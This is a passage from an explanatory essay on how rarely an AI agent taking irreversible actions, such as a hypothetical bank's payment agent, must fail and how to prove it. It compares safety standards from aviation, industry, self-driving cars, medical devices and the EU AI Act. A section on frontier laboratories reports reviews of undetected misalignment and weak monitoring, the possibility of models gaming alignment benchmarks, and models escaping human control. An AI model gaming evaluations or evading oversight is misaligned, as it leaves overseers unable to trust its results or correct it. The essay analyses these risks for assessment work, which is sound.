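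Aviation bodies have been adapting the process to machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have a joint project, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, on how to develop and certify aircraft products that use machine learning. The project extends development assurance to areas such as the choice of training data, so following it wouldn't by itself give the invented bank a failure rate for its agent.

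### Industrial safety levels

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor overheats, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how much failure-free operation would support each limit. These are the figures for functions that operate continuously:

| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed, at 95% confidence | Years for one copy |
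|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,247 |

The bank's target of one wrong transfer a year equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is 11 times looser than the IEC 61508 limit for SIL 1. The standard also sets limits per demand, but only for functions that act no more than once a year, so the per-hour comparison is the appropriate one. The per-demand limit for SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 demands, and the bank's target, counted per transfer, is about 730 times stricter. A system advertised as having "SIL 4" reliability per transaction could therefore let through up to two wrong transfers a day.

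Software inherits the level of the safety function it helps perform. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends development methods but, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves the reliability its level implies. They think such a demonstration should be routine, but know of very few cases in which a developer has given assessors an adequate one.

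Some developers try to use past operation as the demonstration. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is more than three times the amount in the table, but Ladkin and Littlewood would not accept the hours alone, because the calculation is valid only if the software detects and records every failure, the runs are independent, and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

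Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical distribution of inputs because a single new kind of input can invalidate the estimate. For example, some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records of normal use won't include that combination, so they may show no failures. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally switch to maintenance mode and stop doing its job.

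In another example, from a real assessment, the developer assured the assessors that the software did not depend on GPS and had deliberately tried to avoid such a dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. The invented bank could likewise disconnect each service that its agent supposedly doesn't need. This test takes little effort and could reveal a dependency that might never show up in millions of ordinary transfers.

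Memory can undermine the calculation too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe how the Linux operating system deliberately starts with leftover data in part of its memory, which it uses to generate random numbers. Each run therefore depends slightly on the one before. The problem is larger for an agent that keeps notes from one payment to the next, since one mistaken note could cause many wrong transfers.

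### Self-driving cars

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The developer sets the acceptance criteria. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it lets two developers comply while accepting very different risks. After release, the developer must track indicators that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case.

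Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the criteria it uses to judge whether a new software release poses an unreasonable risk. The criteria cover predicted collisions, tests of how the car avoids collisions, compliance with traffic rules, and engineering and security reviews. They describe how Waymo decides but don't include the thresholds a release must meet. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads.

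On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a few days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had appeared to try to bypass a traffic break run by the highway patrol. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five US areas where it had been allowing it.

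Waymo told Paoletto that the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so a release criterion that counted only crashes would have missed them. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That finding and the DMV's concern can both be justified, because a car may be safer than a human driver overall and still endanger a road crew, whose members are exposed to a particular fault every time a car enters their work zone.

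Waymo had tried to fix the fault before. Similar incidents in May led to restrictions and corrective actions, and Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that November's halt was the second in California that year. The recurrence supports Littlewood's cautious rule that an assessor should treat repaired software as new and start counting again.

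According to KQED, the DMV will keep the restriction in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A numerical test might require the cars to enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed work zones they encounter. To show this with 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Simulation could supply many of them if the simulated cones, signs and lorries resembled the ones the cars had misidentified.

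### Planning for changes to medical devices

AI-based medical devices often need updates, and requiring a full application for each update would discourage manufacturers from correcting known faults. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each change, the results required, and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

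Under this approach, the manufacturer chooses a pass mark before seeing the new version's results, which removes one temptation to approve a bad update. It helps less when the change comes from outside the model. In the Toronto kidney trial, the model failed mainly because the hospital's new images were in a different file format. A plan for retraining the model would not have covered that, because nobody had planned to change the model's inputs.

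The hypothetical bank would have the same difficulty with a rented model. It could write a good plan for editing its agent's instructions, but the supplier might change the model on its own schedule. The bank would need a contract that guaranteed advance notice, or a fixed version that stayed available while it tested the next one.

### The EU AI Act

Levy and Perl argue that no major AI framework specifies a numerical level of acceptable risk. The EU AI Act doesn't specify one, but it requires developers of high-risk systems to set numerical thresholds of their own. Under Article 9, they must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. They must also judge any remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state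 the accuracy.

A developer could meet the requirement to set a threshold by choosing a failure rate of one in 100 or one in a million, as long as it could defend the choice. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the developer can do the assessment itself. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers, who objects that providers largely certify their own compliance without independent technical scrutiny. Readers also can't learn much about rare failures from an average accuracy figure in the instructions.

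The Act doesn't classify AI systems by whether their actions can be reversed. It lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that sends payments. If the invented bank operated in the EU, its transfer agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though the bank can't recall a transfer, while an applicant can appeal a refused loan. The bank would still have to follow other financial rules.

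Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the EU AI Act's general wording into technical requirements, and a developer that follows one is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for these standards. The original law applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so a developer has to check which timetable applies to its product.

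The United States has relied mainly on voluntary guidance. Levy and Perl report that the country had no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026 and that NIST's voluntary risk management framework had become a common reference worldwide.

### How frontier laboratories justify a release

Anthropic's published risk assessments are among the most detailed of any AI developer, but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words instead of rates. The report calls the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) "low". It considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected. It concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" for irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models.

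The FAA gives phrases such as "extremely improbable" a range of probabilities and a unit of exposure, so they can support precise claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it.

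Outside reviewers can still judge the reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

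The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Examples found only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the approver needs an upper bound on what it can do, which has become hard to obtain. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that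 the company's best task-based tests of automated research could also no longer distinguish between strong models.

By November, METR was less comfortable with part of the argument. With much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer has to repeat an argument from limited capability for each stronger model, whereas the invented bank's payment cap would limit losses from a single transfer however capable its agent became.

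Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The commentary on Anthropic's report says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help prevent misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. Under the FAA's limit for hidden failures, a safeguard that can stay broken for eleven months would be allowed to break no more than about once in 900 years.

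## What a standard for irreversible actions would have to specify

No current rule specifies how rarely the invented bank's transfer agent must fail, or how the bank must prove that the agent meets that limit. Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure that would settle both for AI in general. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

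The proposal compares the authority's decision to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The best part of the proposal is that it keeps the stages apart, because officials have to judge how many misdirected payments the public should tolerate, while engineers have to estimate how many an agent will make.

### How the proposed test works

Levy and Katz (2021) designed the test, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), for networks that classify images by giving every possible label a confidence score. The tester takes an image that the network labels correctly, makes many slightly altered copies (1,000 or 10,000 in their experiments), and records the highest score any wrong label gets on each copy. A copy counts as a failure if that score exceeds a threshold such as 0.6.

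Failures may be too rare to appear among the altered copies, so RoMA fits a normal curve to the scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold. In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of altered copies should fail.

This works only if the scores follow a normal distribution, which RoMA checks with a standard statistical test. If they don't, it replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to bring the distribution as close to normal as possible, and repeats the test. If the transformed scores also fail, RoMA gives no result. The original scores passed the test for fewer than 13% of 10,000 images. With the transformation, RoMA gave a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

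In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method to whole categories by averaging the results for a sample of images. With 100 images per category, they estimated that a small network was between 99.52% and 99.91% robust, allowing for an error of five percentage points.

Levy and Perl illustrate the full procedure with a car's emergency braking system. They borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among three hazards: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The sum over all the hazards must stay within the limit:

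sum of (how often the hazard occurs × failure probability when it does) ≤ 10⁻⁹

If glare were present 1% of the time and the system failed in glare with probability 10⁻⁸, glare would contribute 10⁻¹⁰ to the overall failure probability, a tenth of the allowance. The case study describes these steps but reports no measurements from a braking system.

### Where the normal curve fails

Under a normal curve, the probability of a score more than six standard deviations above the average is about 10⁻⁹. The highest of a thousand samples is usually only a little more than three standard deviations above the average. A normality check can show that most of the scores look normally distributed, but the certificate would depend on a part of the curve that no sample reached.

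The evidence for RoMA's accuracy also comes from systems that fail often. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared it with an exact count on six very small networks and found that the two agreed to within about one percentage point. Those networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs, and a difference of one percentage point is ten million times the aviation limit.

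The same study tested RoMA on two versions of a small language model that classified sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores looked normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they added typing errors, the scores did not look normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate for one version was still close, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. This is encouraging for failure rates of around 5%, but it is not evidence about rates of one in a million.

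Levy and Perl acknowledge this weakness. Where the scores aren't normally distributed, they suggest either testing every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the certified domain, for instance by covering substituted words instead of typing errors. Narrowing is honest if the certificate says that it excludes typing errors. But the bank's customers will still make them, and a standard should require tests on the kinds of input the system will receive, whether or not they suit the formula.

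gRoMA also skips any image that the network gets wrong before anyone alters it. The network in the 2023 test misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, and none of those mistakes lowered its robustness score. Applied in the same way to the hypothetical transfer agent, the test would leave out exactly those requests that the agent always mishandles.

Then there is the sample size. gRoMA limits its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl note lets a developer work out in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ needs at 99% confidence. If the scores can take any value from 0 to 1, the answer is

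n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion. A standard could keep the two stages and replace RoMA with direct counts of failures on real requests.

### Why an average is not enough

A single failure rate treats all failures alike, and multiplying it by the average loss doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. By that definition, a hypothetical system that loses $100 in 1% of its actions is as risky as one that loses $1 million in one action per million, because both lose $1 per action on average.

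| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per action | $1 | $1 |
| 99.9% quantile | $100 | $0 |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% of actions | $100 | $100 |
| Mean loss in the worst 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Mean loss in the worst millionth | $100 | $1,000,000 |

The 99.9% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 99.9% of actions do not exceed. B looks perfect by this measure because its one disaster is among the worst 0.1% of actions, whose losses do not affect the quantile.

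Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over a chosen worst share of actions. It takes the whole tail into account, but the result depends on where the tail begins. At 1%, B's single disaster is averaged over 10,000 actions and the two systems tie. The full difference is visible only when the tail shrinks to a millionth. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models to adjust to different tail levels but offers no rule for choosing the level in a given deployment.

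A standard also has to choose its formula with care. *SHARP* (2026), which scores language models for social harm, defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. That suits its continuous scores, but most payments lose nothing. The 99% quantile is $0 for both A and B, every action loses at least $0, and the formula returns the plain average of $1. A version that Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use for testing business agents avoids this:

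CVaR = the minimum over η of [η + average of max(loss − η, 0) / tail share]

For a 1% tail, the minimum for both systems is $1 / 0.01 = $100, at η = 0. The labels for tail levels also vary, since SHARP uses 0.95 for the worst 5%, while *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) would use 0.05.

An exceedance curve shows the probability of losing more than each amount of money, so there is no need to choose a level. A's curve stays at 1% up to $100, then drops to zero. B's stays at one in a million up to $1 million. The curves cross at $100, so A is worse for anyone who fears small losses and B is worse for anyone who fears ruin. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots nearly the same curve for agents' workflows, with the axes swapped.

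A test can easily miss the far end of the curve. In 10,000 test actions, B has a 99% chance of losing nothing. Chatrath and colleagues calculate an upper bound on CVaR by repeatedly resampling the test results, but if every result is zero, the bound is zero too. They therefore also report how many observations fell in the tail, and give a verdict of "insufficient evidence" when there are too few. If B loses nothing in the test, the zero-failure rule still allows for a failure rate of up to 0.03%. The tester can turn that rate into a limit on B's average loss only by knowing the most that one action can lose. If that maximum is $1 million, the average loss is at most $300 per action.

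### What an approval covers

A standard has to define the covered actions by their effects, because a list of tools would be out of date at the next software release. An action could count as irreversible if the operator cannot fully restore the earlier state within 24 hours for less than 1% of the sum involved. The definition should also include steps that lead to a later loss. If an agent changes a supplier's account number in the bank's records, a clerk can prevent the loss only by changing it back before the next payment goes out. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes a similar point about long tasks, in which an early irreversible action limits later corrections.

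The standard would have to describe the operating domain in terms that software can check on every request, such as domestic payments in one currency from typed invoices. Requests outside that domain would go to a clerk. An independent tester should draw the test cases at random from requests that arrived after the developer froze the system, since a developer could leave out hard cases or train on old ones. Fraud needs separate attack tests because past requests don't show what a thief will try next. Levy and Perl's certificate excludes deliberate attacks.

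The unit of exposure is easy to manipulate. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of risk leaves room for interpretation, including over which events the probability describes. If the hypothetical agent takes 40 steps to make a payment, one wrong transfer in 7.3 million payments is also one in 292 million steps, which sounds much safer. In the braking example, the limit is per hour but gRoMA's result is per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. The unit should be the irreversible action. The approval should also cap the number of actions per year, because a rate alone doesn't limit the number of victims.

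### Limits and test plans

Losses of different sizes need different limits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agents' failures by how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had and whether anyone could have detected the problem beforehand. Those ratings depend on judgement, whereas the money lost on a payment is easier to check. The standard could set a maximum frequency for each range of losses, as aviation does for classes of failure. This would fix a few points on the exceedance curve.

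The strictest of these limits will be impossible to verify by testing. If the limit allows the bank to lose more than £100,000 at most once a century, the zero-failure rule requires 300 years without such a loss. The standard should let a developer meet that limit by design, with a payment cap or a delay that engineers can verify.

Where testing can verify a failure limit, the standard must fix the confidence level, the number of cases and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Chatrath and colleagues add that the developer should tune the system on one set of cases and test it on another, with a new test set after any adjustment made after seeing the results. Someone must also register every attempt, because repeated attempts can get an agent approved by chance. An agent exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who submits 20 such agents has a 64%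 chance of getting at least one approved.

Failures can be related both within a test and between customers. Chatrath and colleagues require testers to group results by patient, customer or site when cases within a group resemble one another. A standard should also consider everyone who uses the same model. Suppose 100 banks each use an agent that misdirects payments on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, about one bank is affected on an average day. If all the banks rent the same agent and it fails everywhere at once, the average is the same, but on one day in 100 every bank misdirects payments. No certificate issued to a single bank would reveal this, so the authority needs a register of which approved systems share a model, a supplier or a data source.

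### What counts as evidence

The bound on failures can only be as reliable as the grader. The standard should set a minimum detection rate, measured with planted failures that the grader can't distinguish from real cases. The tester should then divide the bound by the measured rate, which is 0.9 for a grader that catches 90% of failures. People should recheck every flag, since false alarms would otherwise outnumber the real failures in the count.

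A standard should set strict rules for extrapolation. RoMA extrapolates from a fitted curve, and Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest scores in a test. Schwarzer and Niekum show that even when the tail follows a straight line, chance variation in those top scores leaves an error that no improvement in the fitting method can remove. A sensible rule would allow forecasts to be used as grounds for rejecting a system or to direct testing to the riskiest inputs, but never as grounds for approving a system.

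A standard should credit gates and human reviewers only with the errors they have been shown to catch. Chatrath and colleagues test the agent and its reviewers as one system. In their study of 16 agents auditing medical records, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Where nobody has measured the reviewers, Chatrath and colleagues make approval conditional and state the lowest success rate at which the system would still pass. The invented bank's gate and clerks may together need to stop 99.9% of the agent's errors, and the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment fell far short of that rate.

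### After approval

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change of domain. Developers and regulators will argue about what "material" means, so the standard should define it by a measurement, such as how often the old and new versions disagree on replayed requests.

The certificate should list in advance the events that suspend it, such as a set number of confirmed failures, a broken monitor or an action that bypassed the gate. Suspension should be automatic, because staff who have to decide on the day, with customers waiting, are likely to find reasons to keep the system running.

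Customers learn very little from a verdict of "certified" alone. The developer should also publish the number of cases, failures, exclusions and earlier attempts, along with the grader's accuracy and every assumption behind the result. It can keep the gate's exact thresholds private, because they would help a thief.

### A sample certificate

Suppose the invented bank limits its agent to payments of £5,000 and runs the agent and its gate in shadow deployment for 60 days. In 1.2 million requests, reviewers find 120 errors by the agent, and the gate has stopped all 120. The reviewers also catch 285 of 300 planted errors, enough to show that they detect at least 90%. No known error got past the gate, so the upper bound on wrong transfers is

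3 / (1,200,000 × 0.9) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per transfer

At full traffic that would be about 20 wrong transfers a year, when the bank's target is one. At 900 transfers a day it would be 0.9 a year. The authority can therefore approve the agent for 900 transfers a day, on this invented certificate:

| Clause | Entry |
|---|---|
| Covered actions | Payments of up to £5,000, final once sent |
| Operating domain and sampling | Domestic requests in one currency from typed invoices; every such request over 60 days |
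| Unit of exposure | One transfer; at most 900 a day, chosen at random from eligible requests |
| Severity limits | Wrong transfers: at most one a year on average. Single losses above £5,000: blocked by the payment cap. Daily losses above £500,000: blocked by a ceiling on total payments |
| Confidence and permitted failures | 95%; no failures permitted past the gate, none found |
| Dependence | No bad days in 60; faults that affect a whole day may still occur on up to 4.9% of days |
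| Grader accuracy | At least 90% of failures detected |
| Extrapolation | None used |
| Credit for the gate | Tested together with the agent; no separate credit for planted errors |
| Retesting | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or gate suspends approval until the bank has compared both versions |
| Suspension | The second confirmed wrong transfer within 12 months, or any payment that bypasses the gate |
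| Disclosure | All counts, exclusions, earlier attempts and assumptions |

How much the agent may do depends on the entry on the gate. If the gate had also caught 3,000 planted errors without a miss, and the authority accepted that as proof of how it handles the agent's own errors, the same data would support full traffic. The sample certificate does not count planted errors as such proof because they may be easier to catch than the agent's own.

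The entry on dependence is the weakest. A rate of 4.9% would mean about 18 bad days a year, each of which could cost up to £500,000. The suspension rule should end such a fault on its first day, but only if somebody notices the wrong transfers that day. An authority could reasonably ask for more days of testing or a lower ceiling.

The suspension rule also has a drawback, because an agent exactly at its certified limit would have about a 23% chance of being suspended in any year. The bank can accept this because its clerks could go back to handling 900 payments a day.

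### Objections to a numerical standard

One objection to a numerical standard is false precision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive comparable numerical limits for frontier developers, but finds the evidence on biological misuse too limited to support one. Inventing a number would do harm because people would rely on it. For payments, by contrast, the bank can count both the transfers and the mistakes. A standard should set numerical limits only for actions that happen often enough to count, and the result for all others should be "insufficient evidence".

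Unknown kinds of failure are a harder problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that classical risk assessment fits AI poorly because it assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. Random testing can count kinds of mistake that nobody had imagined, as long as the grader compares each payment with the right payment. But this works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample, under conditions that occurred during the test. The 4.9% in the sample certificate measures how much remains unknown.

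Companies will also try to game the rules. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a measurement method that puts their systems in a lower risk class. Random cases, an independent tester and a register of attempts prevent the easiest tricks. But a developer could still define the covered actions too narrowly, so the authority has to write that definition itself.

This testing would be harder for a small firm than for a bank. If the agent and the clerks disagreed on 0.5% of requests, the 60-day trial would produce 6,000 disagreements, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, which a bank can manage. A small firm that makes 20 payments a day would need three years of its own payments to support a target of one wrong transfer a year. It would have to rely on evidence from other users of the same agent, and that evidence counts only if their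 requests resemble its own.

The dispute over who sets the limit is political, and no test can settle it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. Developers have mostly avoided the question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe public safety risks".

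A standard could set two risk thresholds, as Britain's nuclear industry does. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the industry treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. Risks between the two can be argued case by case, which seems wiser for a new technology than a single pass mark. For payments, the authority could start from the error rate of human clerks. The bank shouldn't set the thresholds alone, because its customers and their suppliers may bear the losses.

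### Limiting actions instead of certifying behaviour

A more radical objection is that regulators should restrict what the system can do instead of certifying its behaviour. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue in *Controllable AI* (2026) that training alone can't certify behaviour that depends on context, because nobody can list every context in advance. They propose feedback control, in which a separate mechanism measures what the model is doing as it runs and corrects it. Engineers used feedback control to make aircraft and chemical plants dependable without complete mathematical models of jet engines or reactors.

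If an action can't be undone, any error has to be caught beforehand. Caps, delays and blocked routes are crude ways to do this, but they have advantages over a certified failure rate. They work whatever the agent's failure rate is, they still work when the model changes, and engineers can test them directly. However, they also stop good actions and miss some bad ones. A £5,000 cap on payments sends every house purchase to a clerk and lets a mistaken £400 payment through.

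A standard should therefore require limits first and use statistical evidence to decide how loose they can be. In the sample certificate, the payment cap limited how much a single transfer could lose, and the limit of 900 transfers a day cut the expected number of wrong transfers from about 20 a year to below one. The bank still needed 1.2 million test cases to know that 900 was low enough.
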